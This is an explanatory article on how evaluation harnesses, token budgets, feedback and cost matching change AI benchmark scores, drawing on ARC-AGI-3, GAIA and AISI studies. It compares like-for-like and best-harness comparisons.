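On a long task, the record eventually exceeds what the model can read at once. The harness can delete the oldest part (truncation) or replace it with a summary (compaction). Truncation can remove an early discovery that the model still needs. Compaction usually preserves the main points but can lose details, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges, and OpenAI's coding tool Codex now keeps searchable notes as well. If the harness neither truncates nor compacts the record in time, the attempt may end. In Starace's study, 33 attempts failed because the prompt had grown too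 long, 27 of them from one model in one harness.

Finally, the harness determines what happens after an error, such as a web page that won't load. It can show the model the error message, retry, or end the attempt. On Starace's harder questions, a simple loop still reached the right answer in 38% of the attempts that hit a tool error, compared with 57% for a harness with a separate checking step. The checking step may have caught mistakes, but the two harnesses also had different tools, and Starace did not establish the cause.

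Extra structure can also hurt performance. When Starace made Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, write a full plan before acting, its score on the easier questions fell from 46% to 23%.

### The ARC-AGI-3 scores

ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the scoring at the launch in March 2026. If the second-best of ten first-time human players needed *h* actions to finish a level and the model needed *a*, the model's score for that level was

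$$\min\left(1,\;(h/a)^2\right)$$

A model that took twice as many actions as the human to finish a level therefore scored 25% on it. If a harness makes a model repeat its experiments, the model can lose most of the points on a level it solves.

In July 2026 OpenAI argued that ARC Prize's harness was doing this to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had an official score of 7.8%. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest entries once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and its own products retain it. On the 25 public games, Sol scored 13.3% in the official harness and 38.3% in a version with retained reasoning and compaction. It also used about a sixth as many output tokens in the second version.

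The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had just set the official record with 30.2%. Sol was 22 points behind in the official results. OpenAI's figure of 38.3% would put Sol 8 points ahead of Opus 5, but it comes from a different harness and different games. Official scores use a "Semi-Private" set, which ARC Prize doesn't publish but has to send to the developers' servers to run the test.

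We can't reliably convert Sol's 38.3% on the public games, obtained with OpenAI's harness, into a Semi-Private score. ARC Prize says in its testing policy that the public games are harder, but without that harness Sol scored higher on them (13.3%) than on the Semi-Private games (7.8%). The estimate also depends on how we carry over the improvement from the harness. It added 25 points on the public games, and adding 25 points to 7.8% gives about 33%, which is ahead of Opus 5. But it also multiplied the public score by about 2.88, and multiplying 7.8% by 2.88 gives about 22%, which is behind Opus 5.

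Neither calculation uses a harness of Opus 5's own. The Decoder expected the model to score higher inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* later claimed 99.95% for Opus 5 in the company's own harness, and mentioned a 100% result that Nvidia obtained with the same model. The Strands harness saved every board to files, which the model could search and analyse with scripts it wrote. That is far more help than retained reasoning and compaction provide. Although the claim comes from the vendor, it suggests that the official 30.2% was as poor a guide to Opus 5's best performance as 7.8% was to Sol's.

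François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, largely accepted OpenAI's point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or include knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that every customer can use. He conceded that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if ARC Prize clearly reports the settings and the cost.

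ARC Prize then tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for retaining reasoning and compacting long records. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, gives results on the Semi-Private set for each reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it replies.

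| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

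The two headline scores come from different rows. When effort is matched, the gap is 36 points at max and 45 at high. The 99.9% is the highest of six results that average 98.3%, and ARC Prize runs each test only once, so the difference between 99.9% and 98.4% may be luck. The difference between the harnesses is far too large to be luck. Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with max effort in the Standard harness.

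The better results were also cheaper at every effort level. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) reports that the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast on the combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses.

Constantin also traces a misleading comparison that spread after the launch, which set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, in which Astra scored 62.7%. Astra's improvement over Sol in the same harness was therefore large, at 55 points, but comparing scores from different harnesses added another 37 points, for a total of 92.

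### How ARC Prize's policy changed

In March, ARC Prize allowed no custom harnesses on its official leaderboard and put results obtained with them on a separate community leaderboard. The foundation wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who had built software for the task. A test with Duke University provided good evidence for this concern. Claude Opus 4.6 with a handmade harness scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

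As of late November, the testing policy recognises both the Standard and the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize writes that they answer different evaluation questions and promises to report their results separately, with clear labels. ARC Prize still adds no tools, such as code execution, by default. The policy also caps each run at $10,000, although every Astra run in the table cost more.

The harness labels are easy to miss. ARC Prize's *Results* has a single column for ARC-AGI-3 and none for the harness. It lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that a result may come from either harness, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2's score came from a provider adapter. A reader should check which harness DeepSeek's model used before concluding that it is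 more than 90 points behind. The top three scores are too close to the maximum, and come from too few runs, to rank those models.

### Five models in three harnesses

The published ARC-AGI-3 results show that a harness can make a very large difference, but not whether the same change would help every model equally. Starace's June 2026 study was designed to test this on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace registered the hypotheses and analysis in advance, then tested five models on 53 easier and 86 harder questions, with three attempts at each question in each harness.

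The first harness, ReAct, is a common baseline in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Planner-Actor-Rater uses the same model to write a plan, carry it out with tools, and check the answer. Planner-then-executor has the model write a complete plan without using tools, then starts a fresh prompt to carry it out. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded on the harder questions.

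| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26 |

A different model scores highest in each harness: GPT-5.5 in ReAct, Opus in Planner-Actor-Rater and Gemini in planner-then-executor. The margins at the top are mostly small, and the 95% intervals extend about 7 to 10 points on either side of each score, so the exact order is uncertain.

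Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. This held for Anthropic's models on the easier questions, where the gaps were 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. But Opus, the strongest of the three, had the largest gap on the harder questions.

That finding is weaker than it looks, because the harnesses had different tools. ReAct kept its original web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. The 28-point gap for Opus is between ReAct and Planner-Actor-Rater, so it reflects the tools as well as the structure of the loop. On the harder questions, the gap between the two harnesses with identical tools is still 26 points for Haiku, but 3 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus, which fits Starace's original prediction. However, the gap is 11 points for Gemini, which outscored Sonnet in every harness, so harness effects do not shrink steadily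 as models improve.

The data are also incomplete. Of 6,255 planned attempts, 5,907 finished without a technical error. Most of the rest failed because Anthropic's service had begun returning an error code that its published software could not read. The table leaves out the attempts affected by this fault, all of which were on Claude models. If we count them as failures, Opus falls from 83.7% to 69.8% in Planner-Actor-Rater, its largest gap shrinks from 28 points to 14, and GPT-5.5 wins in that harness. If they had all succeeded, Opus would have reached 86%. Leaving them out in effect treats them as about as difficult as the other attempts, which may be too generous to Opus if the fault was more common on questions that needed a lot of browsing.

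Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, contrary to the registered plan, because costs in the pilot runs had been unpredictable. Most buyers would leave reasoning on for questions like these. A model that reasons before acting may gain less from a harness that makes it write a plan, so the gaps could be smaller in normal use.

### When rankings survive a change of harness

Starace contrasts these results with Ndzomga's *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), which covered 33 harnesses, more than 70 model configurations and eight benchmarks. Ndzomga found that changing the harness made absolute scores harder to predict but left the rank order stable.

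The overall order of models can be stable across harnesses even if each harness has a different winner. In Starace's table, Sonnet is always fourth and Haiku always fifth, and only the top three models change places. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.7 between any two of the three harnesses. If we added five weaker models that always finished sixth to tenth in the same order, the correlation would rise to 0.96, although the top three would change places as much as before.

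Ndzomga's result therefore supports using scores from different harnesses to separate strong models from weak ones. It gives much less support for using them to choose between two leading models, which is the comparison buyers and journalists usually want. The result also fits Hardy and colleagues' finding, described in the first section, that the reliability of model rankings across harnesses varied widely between benchmarks.

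The size of the harness's effect also depends on what the benchmark tests. Starace cites Gringras (2026), a study of six models in four configurations, which found that the harness had little effect on safety scores when the question format stayed the same. An agent that must find information over dozens of steps has many more chances to lose its notes or misuse a tool than a model that answers a single question.

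### Why one correction does not fit every model

If a harness added the same number of points to every model, correcting for it would be easy. We could write the score of model *m* in harness *h* as

$$S(m,h) = \mu + a_m + b_h$$

where *μ* is an overall average, *a<sub>m</sub>* is the model's advantage and *b<sub>h</sub>* is the harness's. To compare two scores from different harnesses, a reader would subtract the right *b<sub>h</sub>* from each. This fails if the harness helps some models more than others, which statisticians call an interaction. For models A and B in harnesses 1 and 2, the interaction is

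$$I = [S(A,2)-S(A,1)] - [S(B,2)-S(B,1)]$$

If *I* is zero, the gap between the models is the same in both harnesses. Starace rejected the hypothesis that the harness effects were equal across all five models, whichever way the analysis treated the technical errors. The two harnesses with equal tools give a clear example of unequal effects.

| | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor | Change |
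|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.2% | 86.0% | +10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.7% | 82.4% | −1.3 |
| Opus's lead | +8.5 | −3.6 | −12.1 |

Suppose a reader wants to compare the models in planner-then-executor and knows both of Gemini's scores but only the 83.7% for Opus. Gemini gained 10.8 points from switching to that harness, so the reader adds 10.8 to Opus's score and gets 94.5%. That estimate puts Opus 8.5 points ahead, but Opus actually scored 82.4%, 3.6 points behind.

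An average correction can be far off for an individual model. Across the five models, switching from Planner-Actor-Rater to planner-then-executor lowered the score by 3 points on average. Subtracting 3 points would leave Haiku's predicted score 23 points too high and Gemini's 14 points too low. The reader can't safely use a related model's correction either, since the switch lowered Haiku's score by 26 points and Opus's by only 1.

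The evidence for the interaction is stronger than the evidence that the ranking reversed. The interaction of 12.1 points has a standard error of about 4.6 and a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 21, based on Starace's published intervals and assuming the errors for the two models are independent. Neither Opus's lead in one harness nor Gemini's lead in the other is statistically clear when their standard errors are simply combined. If the faulty attempts count as failures, Gemini leads in both harnesses, by 5 and 21 points, and the interaction grows to 15. In either case, applying a single correction to both models would be wrong for at least one of them.

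The effect of a harness can vary with a model's reasoning effort. In ARC Prize's results, switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter raised Astra's score by 81 percentage points at low effort and by 36 at max. Part of the reason is that the Standard score was already 62.7% at max, compared with 17.5% at low, so it had less room to rise.

The reliable remedy is to run every model in every harness, which means four sets of results for two models and two harnesses. A reader who cannot do this can compare the gap in scores with the effect harnesses have had on similar tasks. On questions like GAIA's, a 10-point lead across different harnesses is weak evidence about the models, because changing the harness has moved a single model's score by more than that. A 50-point lead is much harder to attribute to the harness, although the Astra results show that even a gap that large can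 come mostly from the harness when the task depends heavily on memory.

### Using the same harness or the best one for each model

The main advantage of a like-for-like comparison is that no developer can gain by building better software around its own model. It is also easier to check, since outsiders can read one public program instead of a different one for each company. ARC Prize used a minimal harness partly because extra software can make a model's weaknesses harder to see.

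The objection to a common harness is that it can favour one model. Discarding private reasoning does the most harm to models trained to rely on it. A harness that looks identical may also reach the models through different interfaces. One point in dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol was whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked features already available through Anthropic's. If so, the common harness gave Opus 5 an advantage unrelated to reasoning.

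A best-against-best comparison is closer to what customers get, because companies sell models inside products with their own memory and tools. For this reason, OpenAI recommends tests that use the same settings as its products. A best-against-best comparison also avoids penalising a model for differing from the one the evaluator had in mind when writing the harness.

The objection is that the result depends on both the model and the engineering around it. Opus 5 scored 30.2% officially and, by the vendor's account, 99.95% in the Strands harness, with the same underlying model. If a rival scored 60% in its own harness, we could not tell whether it was a worse model or had less software supporting it. The comparison is also unfair if more effort went into one harness than the other, and a developer usually works harder on its own. Chollet's rule reduces the problem by excluding harnesses made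 for the benchmark, but general-purpose software can also differ greatly in quality.

The choice between the two depends on the decision that the comparison is meant to inform.

| Question | Comparison to use |
|---|---|
| Which model is better, apart from the software around it? | Like-for-like, preferably in several harnesses |
| Which finished product should we buy? | Each product in the harness that comes with it |
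| Which model should we put into software we already have? | Like-for-like in that software |
| What could a determined attacker achieve? | Each model in the best harness anyone has found for it |

An evaluator should publish both kinds of comparison when they rank a different model first, or when changing the harness moves a score by more than the gap between the models. Publishing both is also useful when the leading models score close to 100% with one harness. Those scores show that the models can do the tasks with suitable software, but only the lower scores from the other harness can distinguish between them.

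When two companies each have a harness, an evaluator can run both models in each company's harness and in a neutral one. If model A wins all three comparisons, that is good evidence that A is better at those tasks. If each model wins in its own company's harness, the products may be worth comparing, but the results don't support a general claim about which model is better. If A wins in its own company's harness but loses in the other two, its advantage probably comes from that software.

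This takes six sets of results instead of two, but much of the work can be automated. *Reasoning Is More Than the Model* introduces AlphaDiana, a system that standardises the tasks, budgets, marking and records so that evaluators can vary the model and the harness separately. An evaluator who can't run the full set can follow Starace's advice and run one alternative harness. If the score barely changes, that is some reassurance, though a third harness might give a different result. If it changes by 20 points, the evaluator knows not to present the original score as a property of the model.

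## Comparing systems across a range of computing budgets

A comparison between two models is unfair, even in the same harness, if one of them runs out of budget before it can finish. A system that runs out of budget before solving the task scores zero, and so does a system that submits a wrong answer after using a tenth of its budget. A larger budget might have helped only the first.

The Last Ones, a test from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), simulates an attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have suggested that none of them could. AISI also found that the number of tokens a model needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person needs. In its cyber and software tasks, an hour of human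 work took a model millions of tokens and a week of work took billions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first and lowers scores most for systems that are good at long tasks.

### Drawing a cumulative success curve

The remedy is to measure success at many budgets. An evaluator gives every run the largest budget that is affordable, records how many tokens the system had used when it first succeeded, and then works out what share of runs had succeeded by each smaller budget. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, write this as

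$$S(b) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le b)$$

Here *N* is the number of runs, *s<sub>i</sub>* is the final score of run *i* (1 or 0 on a pass-or-fail task), and *κ<sub>i</sub>* is the number of tokens the run had used when it first reached that score. The term **1**(*κ<sub>i</sub>* ≤ *b*) equals 1 if the run reached its final score within budget *b*, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an evaluator makes five runs with a limit of 10 million tokens. Three succeed, after 0.4, 2 and 7 million tokens. The fourth submits a wrong answer at 3 million and stops, and the fifth is still working when it reaches the limit. The curve of success rate against token budget rises to 20% at 0.4 million tokens, 40% at 2 million and 60% at 7 million. With a limit of 1 million, the evaluator would have measured 20%. Evaluators usually draw the budget on a logarithmic axis, because each doubling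 tends to add a similar number of percentage points. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found roughly that pattern.

Using the early part of a long run to estimate how a system performs on a small budget assumes that the system works the same way whatever its limit. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) avoided this assumption by making separate runs at each limit. It gave six models 26 engineering tasks, with time limits ranging from 1/128 of the full time to the full time, which was 4 to 18 hours. The Claude models tended to stop by themselves after about the same share of the limit, however long it was. The first hour of an eight-hour run is therefore probably a poor guide to what such a model would do with a one-hour limit.

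A flattening curve can also mislead. It may flatten because the system makes less progress as a run goes on, or only because the system has already solved the easy tasks, as happens with repeated attempts. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) makes the same point about curves that plot success against task length, and shows that repeated runs on the same tasks can distinguish between the two explanations.

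### Separating unfinished runs from wrong answers

In the five-run example, the fourth and fifth runs both correctly count as failures at 10 million tokens, since neither had solved the task by then. At 20 million, the fourth would still count as a failure because that run is over, but the fifth might have succeeded. Statisticians call a run like the fifth censored, because the observation ended before the outcome was known.

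A larger budget is more likely to help when failed runs hit a limit than when the agent stopped by itself. *DeployBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can get research software running, records how each run ended. DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed 27 of its 51 runs, and 22 of those failures had hit a limit on time or steps. GPT-5.4-Mini failed 47 of 51, but it had stopped by itself in 42 of them. With more budget, many of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's failed runs might have passed, but at most five of GPT-5.4-Mini's. Some runs pass even though they reach the limit. GPT-5.3-Codex ran out of time in 16 runs and passed 7 of them because the software already worked.

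Dropping unfinished runs when calculating a system's score is a mistake. If a system solves 30 tasks out of 100, fails 20 and runs out of budget on 50, dropping those 50 raises its score from 30% to 60%. On *K-Bench* (2026), a test based on real requests to scientific agents, two of the three lowest-ranked systems had more than half of their runs cut short, compared with 3.9% or less for the top four, so dropping those runs would have raised the weakest systems' scores most.

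If all runs had the same limit, the curve is correct up to that limit without adjustment. If the limits differed, the evaluator needs a survival estimate, such as the Kaplan-Meier method from medical statistics. Suppose that 4 of 10 runs succeed within 2 million tokens, and 3 of the other 6 stop there because that is their limit. The remaining 3 continue, and 1 succeeds at 5 million. Counting the stopped runs as failures gives a success rate of 50% at 5 million tokens, and dropping them gives 71%. The survival estimate assumes that the stopped runs would have done as well as the ones that continued, so 1 of the 3 stopped runs would also have succeeded, which gives 60%.

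That assumption is reasonable only if the limit had nothing to do with how the run was going. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats runs as censored if they hit a step limit fixed in advance, but not if the model's own formatting errors ended them. The method also fails if the evaluator gave harder tasks larger budgets, because the runs that continued would then be on harder tasks than those that stopped.

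Even on simple question-and-answer tests, the same token limit can leave some models' answers unfinished much more often than others', depending on the kind of question. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (Yang and Hou, 2026) limited three Qwen models and two DeepSeek models to 2,048 tokens per answer. On MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, 49 of Qwen's 450 outputs reached the limit without giving a final answer, compared with 5 of DeepSeek's 300. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, none of the 750 outputs did.

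Under automatic marking, Qwen scored 82.9% on MATH and DeepSeek scored 75.0%. Counting every cut-off answer as right would raise the scores to 93.8% and 76.7%, so the token limit leaves a range of about 11 points for Qwen and less than 2 for DeepSeek. The upper ends are probably too high. When Yang and Hou gave DeepSeek 8,192 tokens, it completed all five of its cut-off answers, but only three were marked right.

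The marking is also uncertain. The automatic marker had rejected many correct answers, and when a panel of three other models re-marked a selection of the rejected answers, Qwen's 7.9-point lead became a 6.9-point lead for DeepSeek. But the panel checked 93% of the outputs that had counted against DeepSeek and only 31% of those that had counted against Qwen. The study gives clear evidence about which answers were never completed, but it cannot establish which group of models is better at the problems.

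### How much larger budgets raised scores

McFadyen and her colleagues at AISI produced the broadest set of cumulative curves. In their main experiment, they tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Adding earlier AISI data from two cyber tests brought the total to 12 models. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were run on every test. The team ran each model five times per task in each feedback condition, with limits of 5 to 100 million tokens per run.

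All runs in the main experiment used a simple ReAct harness, which summarised the record when it grew too long. A model could submit up to 999 answers per run. In one condition it was told after each submission whether the answer was right, and in the other only that the answer had been saved. To prevent endless repetition, the harness ended a run when a separate model judged that at least three submissions in a row gave the same answer.

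The table compares the score at each benchmark's usual limit with the score at the study's limit, averaged over models and both feedback conditions. Where published limits vary, the table uses the largest as the usual limit. The last column divides the gain in score by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in budget, because the budget increases vary widely.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual limit (tokens) | Study's limit | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
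|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software changes) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

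McFadyen and colleagues conclude that performance on the two software benchmarks has little room to improve beyond their usual token limits. For TerminalBench, the gain is small mainly because the two limits being compared are close together. Its curve is nearly as steep as FrontierMath's per tenfold increase in tokens. TerminalBench's usual limit of 7.3 million tokens is also based on the longest time its leaderboard allows for a task, 3.3 hours, while the median task allows only 15 minutes. AISI reports that a tenfold increase from a lower starting point, 1 million tokens, raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

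The researchers treated a curve as flat if, over the last doubling of the budget, the score rose at a rate of less than 1 point per tenfold increase in budget. By that test, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models were still improving on a set of 71 short hacking exercises at 50 million. Their final scores on these tests are therefore lower bounds on what they could score with a larger budget. On FrontierMath, the curves for the two oldest models flattened early, while most later models kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, only Claude Opus 4.6 was still improving at 5 million.

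A flat curve needs an explanation before anyone treats it as a limit on ability. Two of the five models on The Last Ones had flat curves, probably for opposite reasons: Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, was stuck, while Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, had already completed most of the steps. On HealthBench, every curve flattened within 16,000 tokens. But almost every run ended because the model kept submitting the same answer, so hardly any used the 10 million tokens available. Offering more tokens in this harness therefore didn't help, but we can't tell from this result how well a model would do if it used them to consult medical references, for example.

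Newer models generally gained more from large budgets. On all six benchmarks where the researchers could compare individual tasks, newer models solved more of them, counting a task as solved only if at least two runs solved it. They also solved those tasks more consistently on five of the six benchmarks, but used fewer output tokens per solution on only four. A small-budget test can therefore miss much of the progress between generations, because it ends runs in which newer models would have outperformed older ones.

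AISI's estimates of time horizons depend on how many tokens a model is allowed to use. AISI defines a model's horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. For frontier models, raising the token limit on cyber tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimate from about 2 hours to 14, and the trend over the past year became about 60% steeper. The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change, because the longest task in AISI's cyber set takes 12 hours.

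The study has other limits. It used one harness with deliberately simple methods, so a better harness might raise the curves or change their shape. FrontierMath had only 12 tasks, so each was worth more than 8 points in a single run, and the problems are public, so newer models may have seen them during training. The cyber data came from a partly different set of models and only from runs with feedback. The results are good evidence that budgets can change scores greatly, but the size of each gain may differ for models released since.

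### Telling a system whether its answer is right

The same model can get different scores depending on which submission counts and whether it is told when an answer is right. Suppose it submits a wrong answer, then a right one, then another wrong one. It passes if any correct submission counts, but fails if only the first or only the last counts. If it is told that the second answer is right, it stops there and also passes when only the last submission counts.

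Even when models received no feedback, the study gave credit if any submission was correct. That is more generous than ordinary use, where a user receives one final answer. Marking only the first or the last submission lowered scores on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Scores did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept their correct answers.

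Feedback lets a model rule out wrong answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, submitting repeatedly raised the score by 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 points without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. For the other three benchmarks, the researchers found no statistically clear effect of feedback on whether a run eventually succeeded. They had removed multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam because a model with so many submissions could have found the right answers by guessing.

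A score with feedback measures how well a system searches when an external check can confirm success. This suits uses that come with a reliable check, such as formal proofs, well-tested code and computer break-ins. The score would overstate how useful the system is to a patient asking about symptoms or a manager who wants a strategy, because neither has such a check.

The checker can also make mistakes. Two stronger models re-marked a sample from Humanity's Last Exam and found that the original marker had marked 22 of 184 correct answers wrong. In the feedback condition, a model that gave one of those answers would have been told it was wrong and would have tried something else. Since feedback can help one system more than another, a comparison should give it to both systems or neither, depending on whether the intended user would have it.

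### One long run or several short ones

An evaluator can spend 10 million tokens on one run or on ten runs of 1 million each. McFadyen and colleagues compared these two approaches by counting a task as solved if any of the ten short runs solved it, which is pass@10 with a fixed total budget.

| Benchmark | Total budget (tokens) | One long run | Ten short runs | Total budget at which ten runs pull ahead |
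|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |

Splitting the budget into several short runs helps even at small budgets when each question needs little work and a fresh start may lead to a different answer. When the system has to explore files, write programs or correct earlier mistakes, splitting helps only near the top of the range. Newer models gained less from it. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did better with one long run. The large gain on HealthBench is hard to use because someone has to recognise the best of the ten answers.

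In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) propose a way to find the best length for a run on tasks with a continuous score, by comparing a longer run with repeated independent attempts. If one person makes ten attempts and another makes one, each of the eleven is equally likely to be the best, so the person who made ten wins 10 times out of 11. That win rate equals a 400-point lead on the Elo scale, whatever the task. Continuing a single run is therefore better than starting again as long as the run gains more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens.

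On a puzzle about packing shapes, Kimi K2.7's runs fell below that rate after about 38 million tokens, which suggested dividing a budget of 100 million into three runs. The best of three beat a single long run by 264 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 82% of comparisons, and beat ten short runs by 355 points. The best run length was different for other tasks. When two systems are compared at the same total budget, a fixed split can favour the system it suits better.

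### When the leader depends on the budget

Suppose two systems attempt the same 500 tasks, once each.

| Budget per task | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 40% | 30% |
| 10 million tokens | 45% | 60% |

A leads at 1 million tokens and B leads at 10 million, so neither is better at every budget. B's lead when the two results are averaged, 45% to 42.5%, depends on which budgets the evaluator chose. The data don't support any claim about budgets below 1 million tokens or above 10 million.

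To estimate where the lead changes, we can assume that both curves are straight on a logarithmic axis. If *x* is the base-10 logarithm of the budget in millions of tokens, A scores 40 + 5*x* and B scores 30 + 30*x*. The lines meet at *x* = 0.4, or about 2.5 million tokens. The evaluator should check this estimate against the actual curves, since B might have solved most of its extra tasks only after 8 million tokens.

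The lead near the crossing is also too small to distinguish from noise. With 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points if we treat the two systems' errors as independent, so a lead has to be about 6 points to be clear. On the straight-line estimate, A is clearly ahead from 1 million to about 1.4 million tokens, and B is clearly ahead from about 4.4 million to 10 million. Between 1.4 and 4.4 million, neither is clearly ahead. A paired analysis of the task-by-task results might narrow that range.

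In the engineering tests by Cole and colleagues, the leading system changed with the time limit. GPT models scored highest with short limits, but at the full limit Claude Fable 5.2 led with 54.6%, and GPT-6 Astra came second with 44.2%. Someone who tested only at one end of the range would have picked the wrong system for users at the other end.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores over a range of budgets, documenting the rules on feedback, submissions and parallel runs, and comparing generations of models at the same budgets across a wide range. Readers often lack this information. Of the 61 published sources the researchers checked, 42 did not state a token limit.

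The range should cover the budgets that matter to the decision. For a buyer, one guide is the cost per success, which is the cost of all the runs divided by the number that succeed. The security company Irregular proposed this measure, and AISI found that it falls and then rises as the budget grows, because the extra money goes to runs that will fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for routine work. Someone assessing the risk of misuse should consider larger budgets, because a determined attacker may accept a high cost per success. About 8% of AISI's cyber tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens, and the average run at the higher limit cost only about $10.

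### Matching budgets by tokens, money or time

Tokens are the easiest budget to set, but they measure very different things. In the harness used by *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents that do construction finance, about 97% of the tokens were input, because the harness sent the growing record again at every step. Providers often charge much less for input they have recently processed and stored (cached input) and much more for output. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) calculates the cost of a model call as

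$$C = (I-R-W)\,p_I + R\,p_R + W\,p_W + O\,p_O$$

where *I* is all the input tokens, *R* the input read from the cache, *W* the input written to it, *O* the output, and each *p* the price per token.

Runs that use the same number of tokens can differ widely in cost. Suppose a run uses 10 million tokens, made up of 0.3 million output tokens and 9.7 million input tokens, of which 9 million come from the cache. If there is no separate charge for writing to the cache, the run would cost $17.00 with GPT-5.5 and $1.10 with MiniMax M2.7 at the prices listed in *TraceBench* (2026). Without the cache, the GPT-5.5 run would cost $57.50.

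Matching by money can therefore change the result of a comparison. In the invented example, suppose that a million tokens cost $1 and take 6 minutes with A, but cost $2 and take 3 minutes with B. The straight-line estimates then cross at three different points, depending on whether the systems are matched by tokens, money or time.

| Budget matched by | A's lead ends at | Tokens A has used | Tokens B has used |
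|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 2.5 million tokens | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
| Money | $5.80 | 5.8 million | 2.9 million |
| Time | 6.6 minutes | 1.1 million | 2.2 million |

With 5 million tokens each, B leads by 51% to 43%. With $5 each, A leads by 43% to 42%, because $5 buys only half as many tokens for B as for A.

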